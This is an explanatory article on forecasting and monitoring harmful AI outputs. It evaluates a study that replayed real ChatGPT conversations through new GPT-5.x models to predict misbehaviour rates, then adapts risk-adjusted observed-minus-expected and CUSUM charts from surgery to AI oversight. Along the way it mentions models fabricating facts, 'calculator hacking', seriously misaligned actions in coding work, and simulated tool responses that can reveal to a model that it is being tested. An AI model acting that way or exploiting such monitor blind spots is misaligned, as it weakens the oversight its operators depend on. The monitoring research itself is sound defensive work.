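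An expected count covers only harms the operator has already defined, so Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.4's real traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They calculated that the search would very probably have caught anything more common than about 3 per 100,000, assuming it never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. There is little evidence for that assumption. In retrospect, an automated search of replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it, but that is a single, fairly common behaviour.

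### Did the replay beat simpler forecasts?

Across 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But any forecast that gets the rough order of the categories right will correlate well, because some categories are more than 100 times as common as others. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's old rates are used as the prediction. Both have a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

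The replay did better at predicting the direction of large changes. Williams and colleagues compared it with *Challenging Prompts*, OpenAI's standard test on prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across nine categories of disallowed content and three releases, 13 production rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and Challenging Prompts predicted seven. The replay was wrong about sexual content in GPT-5.2, predicting a fall when the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. GPT-5.4 was the only release for which the researchers made forecasts without knowing the outcomes. It accounted for only four of the 13 changes, and the replay got all four right. When smaller changes are included, the replay predicted 20 of 27 directions correctly and Challenging Prompts predicted 16.

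For the formal tests, the researchers scored forecasts by binomial log-likelihood, averaged over responses and then over categories. This method gives most weight to common behaviours. The forecast for extremism was proportionally further off than the one for fabricated facts, but the error on fabricated facts lowers the score about 40 times as much, because GPT-5.4 fabricates facts 70 times as often as it produces extremist content.

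The main test compared the replay's forecasts with forecasts that assumed GPT-5.2's rates. The replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. If the two methods are equally good, the difference between their scores in each category is as likely to favour one as the other. The researchers therefore tried every combination of signs for the 20 differences, about a million in all, and counted how often the average favoured the replay at least as strongly as it did in the real data. This happened in 66% of the combinations (p = 0.66), so the study provides no evidence that the replay was better.

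Williams and colleagues point out that the replay had a smaller error than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. They argue that large changes matter most. That is reasonable when deciding whether to release a model, but the comparison favours the replay because a forecast of no change must be off by a factor of at least 1.5 in all 11 of those categories. Nobody knows beforehand which categories will change that much.

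The replay scored better than the Challenging Prompts baseline in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). That baseline was not very strong, because the researchers converted its test results into production rates using a line fitted to only three earlier models in each category.

### Revisions before and after the outcomes

The team registered its forecasts publicly. It made the replay more realistic after GPT-5.4's release and filed revised forecasts on April 20, 2026, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found that they had calculated the Challenging Prompts estimates incorrectly and had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

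| Version | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, registered as pre-release | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| April 20, outcomes unseen | Better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | Better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Final, corrected after seeing outcomes | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | Better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

Both corrections made the replay look worse, so there is little reason to suspect the team of adjusting the analysis in its own favour. Williams and colleagues also say that nobody should treat the final result against Challenging Prompts as confirmatory. But an operator that wants to use a forecast in a release decision has to make it before the release, and the March forecasts didn't convincingly beat either alternative. (The published dates don't quite fit together. The measurement window opened on March 12, seven days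 after release, which would put the release a day before the first registration.)

### Changed conversations and imperfect replays

A forecast can fail because users' conversations have changed or because the replay differs from the real service. To separate these causes, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2) = [r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2)]

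where r(5.4) is the production rate. In the first bracket, the model and the conversations are the same, so apart from chance any difference comes from the replay environment. In the second, the model and the environment are the same and only the conversations differ. The two errors can partly cancel if one is too high and the other too low.

The biggest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment accounts for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the replay software generated responses differently from the real service, a problem they say they have since fixed.

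In at least one category, the same model in the same environment had a rate about 2.5 times as high on one set of conversations as on the other. That difference is small enough for a developer who wants a rough forecast, but it is a large case-mix effect for monitoring. Some of it may come from the earlier responses in the conversations, which were written by GPT-5.4 in the newer set and GPT-5.2 in the older one.

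If the replay is wrong by the same factor for both models, an operator can remove the error by multiplying the old model's production rate by the ratio of the new model's replayed rate to the old model's. For harassment, the replayed rates were 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's production rate of 56.0 by 36.5/37.6 gives a forecast of about 54, much closer to the observed 63.4 than the uncorrected forecast of 36.5. For sexual content, however, the correction makes the forecast worse, lowering it from 92 to 81 when the observed rate was 110.

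The typical category varied more within one deployment than between neighbouring ones. Besides updates to OpenAI's standing instructions, one reason may be that users make different requests at different times of year and after major news events. Chance probably adds to the variation, because the weekly samples are small. The GPT-5.2 sample averages about 27,000 conversations a week, in which a behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear two or three times on average, so one case in one week and five in another would be unremarkable.

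### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's private traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. They correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate in a category 63.9% of the time, versus 50% for guessing.

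Some graders read the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't do. Without that reasoning, the average error for misbehaviour other than disallowed content rose from 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference in log-likelihood was not statistically significant.

In a companion analysis of five models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting, which helps explain why they represent current use poorly. An outside auditor could use WildChat to distinguish common failures from rare ones, but not to calculate how many failures to expect.

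Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. This agreement doesn't show that either test predicts harm in real use, because OpenAI has no production harm rates for its competitors' models.

### Forecasts in later system cards

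OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, forecast that 56 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.5 would break the harassment policy if no other safeguard intervened. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models. Most of the drop probably comes from changes in how OpenAI replays or grades conversations, because OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment when it replayed both models through its updated pipeline.

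OpenAI acknowledges that it changed the pipeline too much to check the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly against production, and says it will prioritize such checks in future. An operator that changes its pipeline therefore has to keep the old one running until it has collected the outcomes.

The July card includes a check of the replay environment. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations through GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for other misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the June study, reports a median forecast error of 1.5. The check's figures aren't comparable with that one because they leave out the effect of changing conversations.

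OpenAI also tested whether each error could be due to chance. Most errors for disallowed content could be, but several for other misbehaviour could not. The test detects only large errors when harms are rare. With 20 harmful responses in the replay and about 20 in production, an error must exceed a factor of about 1.7 to be distinguishable from chance.

OpenAI replays agents without letting them act on live systems by having another language model simulate the tools' responses. That model has access to the original session and a copy of the code from that time. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 pick the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones, and it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge for the July card, chose the simulated one 42% of the time. OpenAI warns in a later post, *How we measure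 alignment*, that inconsistent tool responses can reveal to a model that it is in a simulation.

The replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5 in coding work inside OpenAI. OpenAI reports that it found increases of similar size when it monitored real internal use. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that a later replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many high-severity flags for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol.

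### From category totals to single requests

Each of these forecasts covers a whole category. A forecast of 25 hateful responses per 100,000 doesn't identify the requests that lead to them, so the study can't show whether a predicted risk p is calibrated for a particular language or kind of task.

An operator with the same data could test that, because every replayed response has a graded outcome and a request whose features the operator can record. But the data would support only a small model. At a rate of 25 per 100,000, replaying 200,000 conversations yields about 50 hateful responses, enough to fit five coefficients under the rule of thumb of ten events per coefficient. The two extremist responses would be too few to fit even one. OpenAI says its experiments are limited to behaviours that occur in at least about 1 in 200,000 messages, and it leaves rarer ones to targeted testing.

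## Observed minus expected harms

Once every graded request has a predicted risk, the operator can monitor the service by subtraction. After n graded requests, the running total is

D = Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)

where yᵢ is again 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, so D is O − E to date. A harmless response lowers it by p and a harmful one raises it by 1 − p.

A death in surgery raises the total by 0.99 if the patient's risk was 1%, but by only 0.5 if it was 50%. For AI requests, every harm raises the total by almost exactly 1, since even a risky request in the two-group example has a p of only 0.002. The adjustment for case mix therefore comes almost entirely from the harmless responses. Each one lowers the total a hundred times as much after a risky request as after an ordinary one, so when risky traffic rises, the harmless responses lower the total enough to offset the extra harms.

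The slope of the line shows how current harms compare with the predictions, while its height shows the total difference since the chart began. A level stretch means that harms match the predictions. If harm is 50% more common than predicted and the average p is 4 per 100,000, the line climbs by 20 per million requests. With an average p of 6 per 100,000, the same 50% excess makes it climb by 30. To remove this dependence on case mix, the operator can put cumulative E on the horizontal axis instead of the number of requests. The slope is then O/E − 1, so a 50% excess always gives a slope of 0.5.

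### The first plots and their limits

O'Neill, Wigmore and Harrison (2015), in *Debate*, credit the plot to Lovegrove and colleagues, who introduced it to heart surgery in 1997 as the variable life-adjusted display. It shows expected minus observed deaths, so the line falls when results get worse. According to Woodall and colleagues, the vertical axis is often labeled "Lives Saved". O'Neill and colleagues call that reading tempting but inappropriate. The difference includes luck, and the accuracy of the expected deaths depends on the risk model.

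A year later, Poloniecki, Valencia and Littlejohns (1998) published the first control limits for such a plot in *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate*, which analysed 3,983 heart operations at St George's Hospital in London. After each operation, they compared the most recent run of patients, long enough to include 16 expected deaths, with all earlier patients, using a test at the 1% level. They chose 16 because it gives a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the death rate. That chance depends on the number of expected deaths rather than the number of operations. An AI service with 4 harmful outputs per 100,000 requests would need 400,000 graded requests to reach 16 expected harms.

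Over the first 1,338 operations, the hospital had 39% fewer deaths than the Parsonnet score predicted. For the next 313, the score predicted 26.4 deaths, and adjusting for the hospital's earlier record reduced that to 16. The chart crossed its limit because 27 patients died, although that was close to the unadjusted Parsonnet prediction. The alarm therefore depended on comparing the hospital with its own past performance. It may have been false, because a comparison of whole calendar years found no significant change in mortality after adjustment.

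In *Risk-Adjusted Monitoring of Binary Surgical Outcomes*, Steiner, Cook and Farewell (2001) objected that neither of these plots specified how much variation to expect when surgeons are performing well. The objection is slightly overstated for the 1998 chart, which did have limits. But Poloniecki and colleagues had conceded that those limits had no formal false alarm rate, because they repeated the test after every operation.

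### How far chance can move the total

For a single request, y − p equals 1 − p with probability p, and −p otherwise. Its average is zero and its variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If the outcomes are independent, the variances add:

variance of O − E = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Morton, Mengersen and colleagues (2010), in *Sequential analysis of uncommon adverse outcomes*, draw limits two standard deviations either side of zero with this formula, and recommend exact limits when counts are small. In surgery the variance can be well below E. A hundred patients with a 50% risk each have an E of 50 and a variance of 25. When harms are rare, 1 − p is almost 1 and the variance is almost E itself. In a million requests of the two-group traffic, E is 39.80 and the variance is 39.76. The operator can therefore use

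z = (O − E) / √E

which expresses the excess in standard deviations.

Suppose the operator grades a million turns a week. In the first week, the expected number of harmful outputs, E, is 40, and the graders find 55. In the second week, the share of risky requests has doubled, E is 60, and the graders find 62.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Both weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected (E) | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Observed (O) | 55 | 62 | 117 |
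| O/E | 1.38 | 1.03 | 1.17 |
| z | 2.4 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

The week with 55 harmful outputs is more worrying than the week with 62. If nothing had changed, a count of 55 or more would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time. The 95% interval for that week's O/E is 1.04 to 1.79. The other week's count of 62 is about the number expected from its riskier traffic.

A z of 2.4 is correct only if E is known exactly. If the risk model's overall level comes from a reference period with only 40 harmful outputs, E has a standard error of about 6.3, as large as the chance variation in O. The variance of O − E then doubles to 80, and z falls to 1.7. With 400 harmful outputs in the reference period, z would be 2.3.

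The table also shows a weakness of limits drawn around a running total. After week 1 the total is 15, outside the limit of 12.6. After week 2 it is 17, but the limit has widened to 20, so the total is back within it. A short-lived fault in the first week would now be easy to overlook.

The problem gets worse the longer the chart runs. As Woodall and colleagues explain, the total is a random walk with no tendency to return to zero. After a year at 40 expected harms a week, the limit is about 91, and the total could easily be at −46 by luck alone, a buffer that statisticians call "credit". If harm then rises by half, the total climbs by 20 a week and takes more than seven weeks to reach the limit. On a chart started that day, it would typically take less than a week.

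### Plots or likelihood-ratio charts

Surgeons and statisticians have argued over whether the plot is good enough despite this weakness. O'Neill and colleagues favour it because a surgical team can build it without specialist software and read it at a glance. They argue that a team shouldn't wait for statistical significance before thinking about a bad trend, because patients may die in the meantime. But in their own simulations, only 23% of surgeons whose patients died at a rate of 2% instead of the expected 1% had crossed a 95% limit by 200 operations.

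Steiner and Woodall (2016) replied in *Debate* by running the same scenarios on a CUSUM with likelihood-ratio scores, which can't build up credit because it never falls below zero. They designed it to detect a doubling of the odds of death.

| Scenario | When checked | O − E plots past the limit | CUSUMs past the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality 5%, as expected | Patient 200 | 3% | 3% |
| Mortality 2% instead of 1% | Patient 50 | 8% | 5% |
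| Mortality 2% instead of 1% | Patient 200 | 21% | 32% |
| Mortality 10%, as expected, then six deaths in a row | Patient 100 | 32% | 100% |
| Mortality 10%, as expected, then 12.5% from patient 100 | Patient 200 | 7% | 12% |

The CUSUM's 100% is less impressive than it looks, because the run of six deaths has to cause a signal whatever came before it. Each death adds about 0.6, so the run adds 3.6, and the limit was 3.4. The plot's 32% does show that credit from earlier good results can hide a run of deaths. By 200 patients, the CUSUM had detected more of the smaller, steadier changes than the plot had, but it still missed most of them. Neither side's simulations included patients with different risks. Neuburger, Walker and colleagues (2017) note in *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data* that systematic comparisons of such charts are scarce.

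Real hospital records show the same difference in speed. Morton and colleagues followed 2,575 joint operations at one Australian hospital, where 30 patients developed deep infections and the risk model predicted 21.8. The CUSUM signalled in 2004 and again in 2005, but the O − E line didn't reach its upper limit until August 2006.

However, faster detection can also mean more false alarms. In *Risk-Adjusted Cumulative Sum for Early Detection of Hospitals With Excess Perioperative Mortality*, Chen, Chidi and colleagues (2023) compared a CUSUM with quarterly O/E ratios at 104 American veterans' hospitals. The CUSUM signalled a median of 49 days before the quarterly report, but it flagged hospitals in 33.3% of quarters, compared with 11.0% for the ratios. Only about 25% of the quarters it flagged also had a high O/E ratio. Some of the others may have included short periods of high mortality that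 the quarterly ratio hid, and some were surely false alarms. The study can't distinguish between them because it judged the CUSUM only against the O/E ratio.

The two sides of the debate agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Steiner and Woodall recommend showing clinicians the O − E plot and marking on it any signals from a CUSUM run in the background. Sherlaw-Johnson had already combined the two charts in *A method for detecting runs of good and bad clinical outcomes* (2005). *Identifying variations in quality of care in Queensland hospitals* describes a state health service that follows his approach and sends hospitals their plots every month.

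Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024) take the combination further in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* by colouring whole stretches of the line. Each coloured stretch runs from the last operation at which the CUSUM was zero to the one at which it signalled. It is red for deterioration and green for improvement, and the chart gives the change in O − E along it. They drew these charts for 45 surgeons in Lyon. One surgeon finished 145 operations with 2.5 fewer major complications than expected, but the coloured chart shows two bad runs along the way, with excesses of two and three complications, between three good ones.

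Cordier and colleagues call the excess in a red stretch "potentially avoidable", which invites the interpretation that O'Neill and colleagues warned against. The calculated excess also tends to be too high, because the chart marks a stretch when harms ran high in it, so even a false alarm shows an apparent excess. Five signals in 145 operations is a lot, and some of them may well be due to chance. An AI operator could still use the design, showing people the O − E line and using the CUSUM to decide when somebody must investigate.

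### Looking every week

When E is 40, the probability of a count of 55 or more in any one week is 1.4%. If the operator checks every week and investigates whenever the count reaches 55, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.986^52, or about 52%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the operator would have to raise the threshold to 62, and would then miss a 50% rise in the harm rate in more than half of the weeks when it was present.

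Repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm more slowly when the tests use a running total, because each test shares most of its data with the one before. Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues (2004), in *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates*, calculated the effect for 371 heart transplants at St George's, which had suspended its programme after a reported run of deaths. Testing the average death rate at the 5% level after every operation gives a 17% chance of a false alarm at some point in the series. For the 1998 chart, a test with a 1% chance of a false alarm at a single look has a 25% chance over the whole series. If the series never ends, any fixed test of this kind eventually raises a false alarm.

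Of seven tests applied to the transplant record, three indicated too many deaths at the end of the series and four didn't. If someone chooses the test after seeing bad results, nobody can calculate its false alarm rate. An AI team has the same problem if it hears about a bad week and then looks for a suitable statistic, so it should write down the test and the threshold before monitoring starts.

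### Many harms from one user

The variance formula assumes that outcomes are independent. Woodall and colleagues describe this assumption as ubiquitous in the field, but it is more reasonable for patients than for users. Suppose someone finds a wording that produces a harmful output 30% of the time and sends it ten times. The requests' features look ordinary, so the ten attempts add only 0.0002 to E, but they add three to O on average. The reference period included such people too, so E can still be right on average, but the harms come in clusters, which makes O vary more than the formula implies.

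If each user's m harmful outputs count as one event of size m, the variance is roughly the expected sum of m² over users, while E is the expected sum of m. Suppose that in a normal week 20 users receive one harmful output each and four persistent users receive five each. E is 40, but the variance is 20 × 1 + 4 × 25, or 120, so the standard deviation is 11 instead of 6.3. A week with 55 harmful outputs, which three extra persistent users would be enough to produce, then has a z of 1.4 instead of 2.4.

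One remedy extends the rule of counting only the first harmful output in each conversation, since a persistent user can simply open a new one. The operator counts each user's first harmful output of the week and drops that user's later turns from both O and E. It must also fit the risk model to first harms only. Otherwise O would fall to 24 in a normal week while E stayed near 40. Alternatively, it can keep every harm and estimate the variance from the data as

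Σ (Oᵤ − Eᵤ)²

where Oᵤ and Eᵤ are the counts for user u. Neither method helps when one person uses many accounts, or when a wording that works spreads online and hundreds of people try it in the same week. In the second case, the operator would want an alarm anyway.

Large severity weights also make the total noisier, as before. With weight sⱼ for harm type j, it becomes

D = Σᵢ Σⱼ sⱼ (yᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ)

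and, for rare and independent harms, its variance is about Σ sⱼ²Eⱼ.

### Choosing which outputs to grade

An operator that can't grade every turn can use p to choose which ones to grade. Suppose the service handles 10 million turns of the two-group traffic, 1% of them risky, and the operator can grade one million.

| | Turns graded | Expected harms, risky | Expected harms, ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
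| Uniform sample | 1,000,000 | 20 | 19.8 | 39.8 |
| All risky turns and 900,000 ordinary ones | 1,000,000 | 200 | 18 | 218 |

For the same amount of grading, the targeted sample should contain over five times as many harmful outputs as the uniform sample. The operator adds up p over the graded turns alone to get E, then compares E with O, the number of harmful outputs among those turns. This needs no sampling weights, because each graded turn adds its own expected harm to E. If harm rises by half everywhere, O in the targeted sample goes from about 218 to 327 and z is 7.4, whereas z in the uniform sample would be 3.2.

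Comparing O with E works only if turns are chosen for grading using nothing but the features that determine p, with random selection among the ordinary turns. If graders also read responses because an output classifier flagged them, O will exceed E even when the system hasn't changed.

Targeting also exposes errors in the risk model that cancel out in the full traffic. The earlier model that predicts 3 harmful outputs per 100,000 ordinary requests and 101 per 100,000 risky ones gives an E of 128 on the targeted sample. About 218 harmful outputs should occur in that sample, so O/E is about 1.7 from the first day.

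The scheme is much less sensitive when harm rises only among ordinary requests. If their harm rate rises by half, the service produces 99 more harmful outputs over the 10 million turns, but graders should find only nine of them. Against a combined E of 218, nine extra harms give a z of 0.6, which is too small to notice. A separate line for ordinary requests has an E of 18, and the same nine harms give a z of 2.1. A uniform sample would give about the same z on its own ordinary line, so targeting loses little sensitivity here as long as the operator keeps the two groups apart. But 18 expected harms is still a small number, and reworded versions of refused requests are likely to end up in the ordinary group.

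An estimate for the whole service does need the sampling weights, which count each ordinary harm as 11. The standard error of the estimated total is then about 12%, compared with 16% for the uniform sample. The gain is modest, even with five times as many harmful outputs in the sample, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 18 ordinary harms. Grading even fewer ordinary turns wouldn't help. The weighted total is most precise when the chance of grading a turn is proportional to √p, which here means grading risky turns ten times as often as ordinary ones, and this scheme is already very close to that ratio.

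## Likelihood-ratio weights for the CUSUM chart

On an O − E plot, months of good results can hide a new run of harms. A CUSUM chart prevents this by never letting its total fall below zero. After request t, the total is

Xₜ = max(0, Xₜ₋₁ + Wₜ)

where Wₜ is the score for that request. The chart signals when X reaches a control limit, h. Steiner and colleagues based the scores on how much likelier each outcome would be if results had got worse.

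### Deriving the weights

Suppose a request has a predicted risk of p. If the system hasn't changed, the odds of harm are p/(1 − p). The operator chooses an odds ratio, R, for the deterioration it most wants to detect. After a deterioration of that size the odds are Rp/(1 − p), so the probability of harm is

Rp / (1 − p + Rp)

Multiplying the odds keeps this probability below 1, whereas doubling a 60% risk would give 120%. For rare harms the difference hardly matters, because doubling the odds almost exactly doubles the risk.

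Dividing by p shows that a harmful output is R/(1 − p + Rp) times as likely if the system has deteriorated as it is otherwise. The probability of a harmless response falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)/(1 − p + Rp), a ratio of 1/(1 − p + Rp). For independent outcomes these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, and the scores are

W = ln[R / (1 − p + Rp)] after a harmful output

W = −ln(1 − p + Rp) after a harmless one

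The likelihood-ratio weights subtract ln(1 − p + Rp) from the total for every request and add ln R if the request is harmful.

With R = 2, the formulas give these scores for surgical patients and for the two kinds of AI request in the earlier example:

| | p | Score after a death or harm | Score otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsonnet score 0 | 2.5% | +0.67 | −0.024 |
| Parsonnet score 50 | 54% | +0.26 | −0.43 |
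| Ordinary request | 0.002% | +0.69 | −0.00002 |
| Risky request | 0.2% | +0.69 | −0.002 |

The surgical scores match those that Steiner and colleagues published. The death of a patient who was more likely than not to die adds only 0.26 to the chart, because it is weak evidence against the surgeon. Among patients with a Parsonnet score of zero, about 28 survivors cancel one death in the same group. For ordinary requests, about 35,000 harmless responses cancel one harmful response.

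A total of 4.5 means that the outcomes since the chart was last at zero are about 90 (e^4.5) times as likely if the odds of harm have doubled as if nothing has changed. This doesn't mean the odds are 90 to 1 that the system got worse, because the total is in effect counted from the starting point that makes the recent results look worst.

### What the weights gain over O − E scores

The usual measure of a chart's speed is its *average run length*, the mean number of cases before it signals. It should be long when nothing has changed, since every signal is then a false alarm, and short after a deterioration. Moustakides proved in 1986 that, among all charts with the same average run length before a change, the one with likelihood-ratio scores has the shortest average run length after it.

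Steiner and colleagues tested how much this matters for heart surgery by comparing their likelihood-ratio chart with a CUSUM that used O − E scores. They set both charts' limits to give a false alarm about every 9,600 patients. When the odds of death doubled, the likelihood-ratio chart signalled after 215 patients on average, and the O − E chart after 485.

Steiner and Woodall note that the theorem holds exactly only if every patient has the same risk, though they think the scores are probably close to optimal otherwise. The theorem also applies only to a deterioration of the size the chart is designed to detect. O − E scores did better for very small changes. In their simulation of a rise in mortality from 10% to 12.5%, designing the chart for that rise instead of a doubling would have increased its detection rate only from 12% to 15%.

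The figure of 9,600 is also too high. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* (Wittenberg, 2022) recalculated it with a much finer numerical method and got 7,388, which 100 million simulated runs confirmed. False alarms would therefore come about 30% more often than Steiner and colleagues believed. The two charts in their comparison may not have had exactly equal false alarm rates, but an error of that size is unlikely to explain the difference between 215 and 485.

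### When every risk is tiny

For small p, ln(1 − p + Rp) is almost exactly (R − 1)p. With R = 2, the two differ by only 0.1% even at the risky requests' p of 0.002. The chart's total is therefore

ln R × O − (R − 1) × E

where O and E include only the requests since the total was last at zero. For R = 2 this becomes 0.693 × O − E, or

0.693 × (O − 1.44E)

The likelihood-ratio chart is thus an O − E chart with a floor at zero and an expected count inflated by 44%. The inflation makes it detect a rise in harm sooner. With plain O − E scores, a normal system's total doesn't tend to fall, so it drifts upwards from the floor and the operator needs a high limit to avoid false alarms. Subtracting 1.44E instead pushes the total back towards zero, which allows a much lower limit. If the harm rate doubles, O grows twice as fast as E, so the total still climbs.

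The advantage remains when risks are tiny, although it is slightly smaller than in surgery. If both charts have a false alarm every 350 expected harms, the better chart needs about 10 expected harms to detect a doubling, and the other needs about 18.

The formula also makes the chart easier to run. Instead of scoring each request separately, the operator can add up O and E over an hour, say, and update the total once. This works if the expected number of harms per hour is far below one. If it is higher, hourly updates can miss a short peak or a return to zero.

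The choice of R can determine whether the chart's total rises or falls. In the earlier example of a bad week, the graders found 55 harmful outputs and the risk model predicted 40, so harm was 38% above expectation. With R = 2, the week's scores add up to 0.693 × 55 − 40, or −1.9, so the total would tend to fall. With R = 1.5, they add up to 0.405 × 55 − 0.5 × 40, or +2.3, so it would tend to rise. An operator that wants to detect a 50% rise in harm should therefore use a chart with R = 1.5, either alone or alongside one with R = 2.

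### How much traffic it takes to detect a doubling

When the harm rate doubles, two harms occur for each one expected, and the total rises by 2 × 0.693 − 1 = 0.386. The total therefore reaches the limit of 4.5 that Steiner and colleagues used after about 12 expected harms. Their result is similar, since 215 patients at a mortality of 6.5% is about 14 expected deaths.

For example, Williams and colleagues found self-harm content in 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses. At that rate, 12 to 14 expected harms correspond to roughly 300,000 to 400,000 graded turns. This is an approximation, because dividing 4.5 by 0.386 ignores both the floor, which stops the total from falling after a lucky start, and the amount by which the last harm usually takes the total past the limit. Allowing for both gives just under 10 expected harms when risks are tiny, or about 260,000 turns.

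Run lengths vary a lot. Gombay, Hussein and Steiner (2011), in *Monitoring binary outcomes using risk-adjusted charts*, simulated the surgical chart 5,000 times with the odds of death doubled from the start. The mean run length was 206 patients and the median was 174, but a quarter of the runs took more than 263 patients and the longest took 1,258.

The amount of evidence depends on the expected number of harms rather than the number of requests. Ten thousand risky requests have an expected count of 20, the same as a million ordinary ones, so they provide as much evidence about a doubling of risk that affects both groups equally. This is another reason to grade risky requests more heavily, but it applies only if the deterioration multiplies the risk in both groups by the same factor.

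### When harm rises by a fixed amount instead

In surgery, a death counts for less when the patient was very ill, but in AI monitoring with these weights, a harmful output counts almost the same after an ordinary request (0.693) as after a risky one (0.691). If every request's risk has doubled, a harmful output is about twice as likely in both cases, so both are almost equally good evidence of the change. This is true even though a harmful answer to a recipe question may seem more alarming than one to a question about weapons.

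A different kind of deterioration requires different weights. Suppose a fault adds 2 per 100,000 to every request's risk, whatever the request is about. The score for a harmful output is then

ln[(p + 0.00002) / p]

For an ordinary request, with a p of 2 per 100,000, the risk doubles from 2 to 4, and a harm adds 0.69 to the total. For a risky request, with a p of 200 per 100,000, the risk rises to 202, and a harm adds 0.01. A harm after an ordinary request now adds about 70 times as much as one after a risky request. Each harmless response lowers the total by about 0.00002, whatever the request's predicted risk.

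Both kinds of fault are plausible. If an output filter that used to stop 90% of harmful responses now stops only 80%, twice as many get through, and every request's risk doubles. If a model starts inserting insults at random, the added risk depends little on the request.

A chart designed for one kind of fault can be slow to detect the other. The table shows the average climb per million turns of the two-group traffic, where 1% of requests are risky:

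| Chart | Every risk doubles | Every risk rises by 2 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| R = 2, all requests | 15.4 | 1.7 |
| Designed for a rise of 2 per 100,000 | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| R = 2, ordinary requests only | 7.6 | 7.6 |

The random fault raises total harms by half, from 39.8 to 59.8 per million, but the main chart hardly climbs. A chart designed for that fault climbs more than four times as fast. Because the designed chart gives so little weight to risky requests, it behaves almost exactly like an R = 2 chart that covers only ordinary ones. An operator therefore doesn't need special weights. It can run the main chart on all requests and a second chart on ordinary requests, although two charts produce more false alarms than one.

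### How much miscalibration the chart can bear

The factor of 1.44 also limits how far the risk model can underpredict harm. If its predictions are too low, O/E is above 1 even though the system hasn't changed. Once O/E exceeds 1.44, the total climbs steadily and triggers a false alarm within days or weeks, depending on traffic. The general threshold is (R − 1)/ln R.

If the predictions are too high, the chart can miss a real deterioration. For example, if the model overestimates every risk by 39% and harm doubles, O/E is only 2/1.39, or 1.44, and the total has no tendency to rise. In general, this happens when the model overestimates risk by a factor of R ln R/(R − 1).

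| R | Total climbs when O/E exceeds | Over-prediction that cancels the climb from an R-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.23 | 22% |
| 2 | 1.44 | 39% |
| 3 | 1.82 | 65% |

A chart designed for smaller changes therefore needs a more accurate risk model.

Random swings eventually take the total past the limit even if it has no tendency to rise. With h = 4.5 and an over-prediction of 39%, detecting a doubling in harm takes about 23 rather than 10 correctly counted expected harms. With h = 8, it takes about 70 rather than 19. If the model overestimates risk by 100%, a system that has become twice as harmful looks normal, and the chart signals no more often than it would by false alarm.

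Much smaller errors than 44% cause trouble in the other direction. These are the average intervals between false alarms with R = 2 and h = 4.5, when risks are tiny:

| O/E with no deterioration | Expected harms between false alarms |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 350 |
| 1.2 | 93 |
| 1.44 | 32 |

An O/E of 1.2 makes false alarms nearly four times as frequent. An operator could easily have an error of that size by chance alone. A reference period that should contain 40 harmful outputs will contain 33 or fewer about 15% of the time, and a model fitted to 33 or fewer predicts too little harm by a factor of at least 1.2. *Risk-adjusted CUSUM charts under model error* proposes a more flexible logistic model that raises the Parsonnet score to a fitted power. That helps when the curve has the wrong shape, but it can't correct for too few harmful outputs in the reference period.

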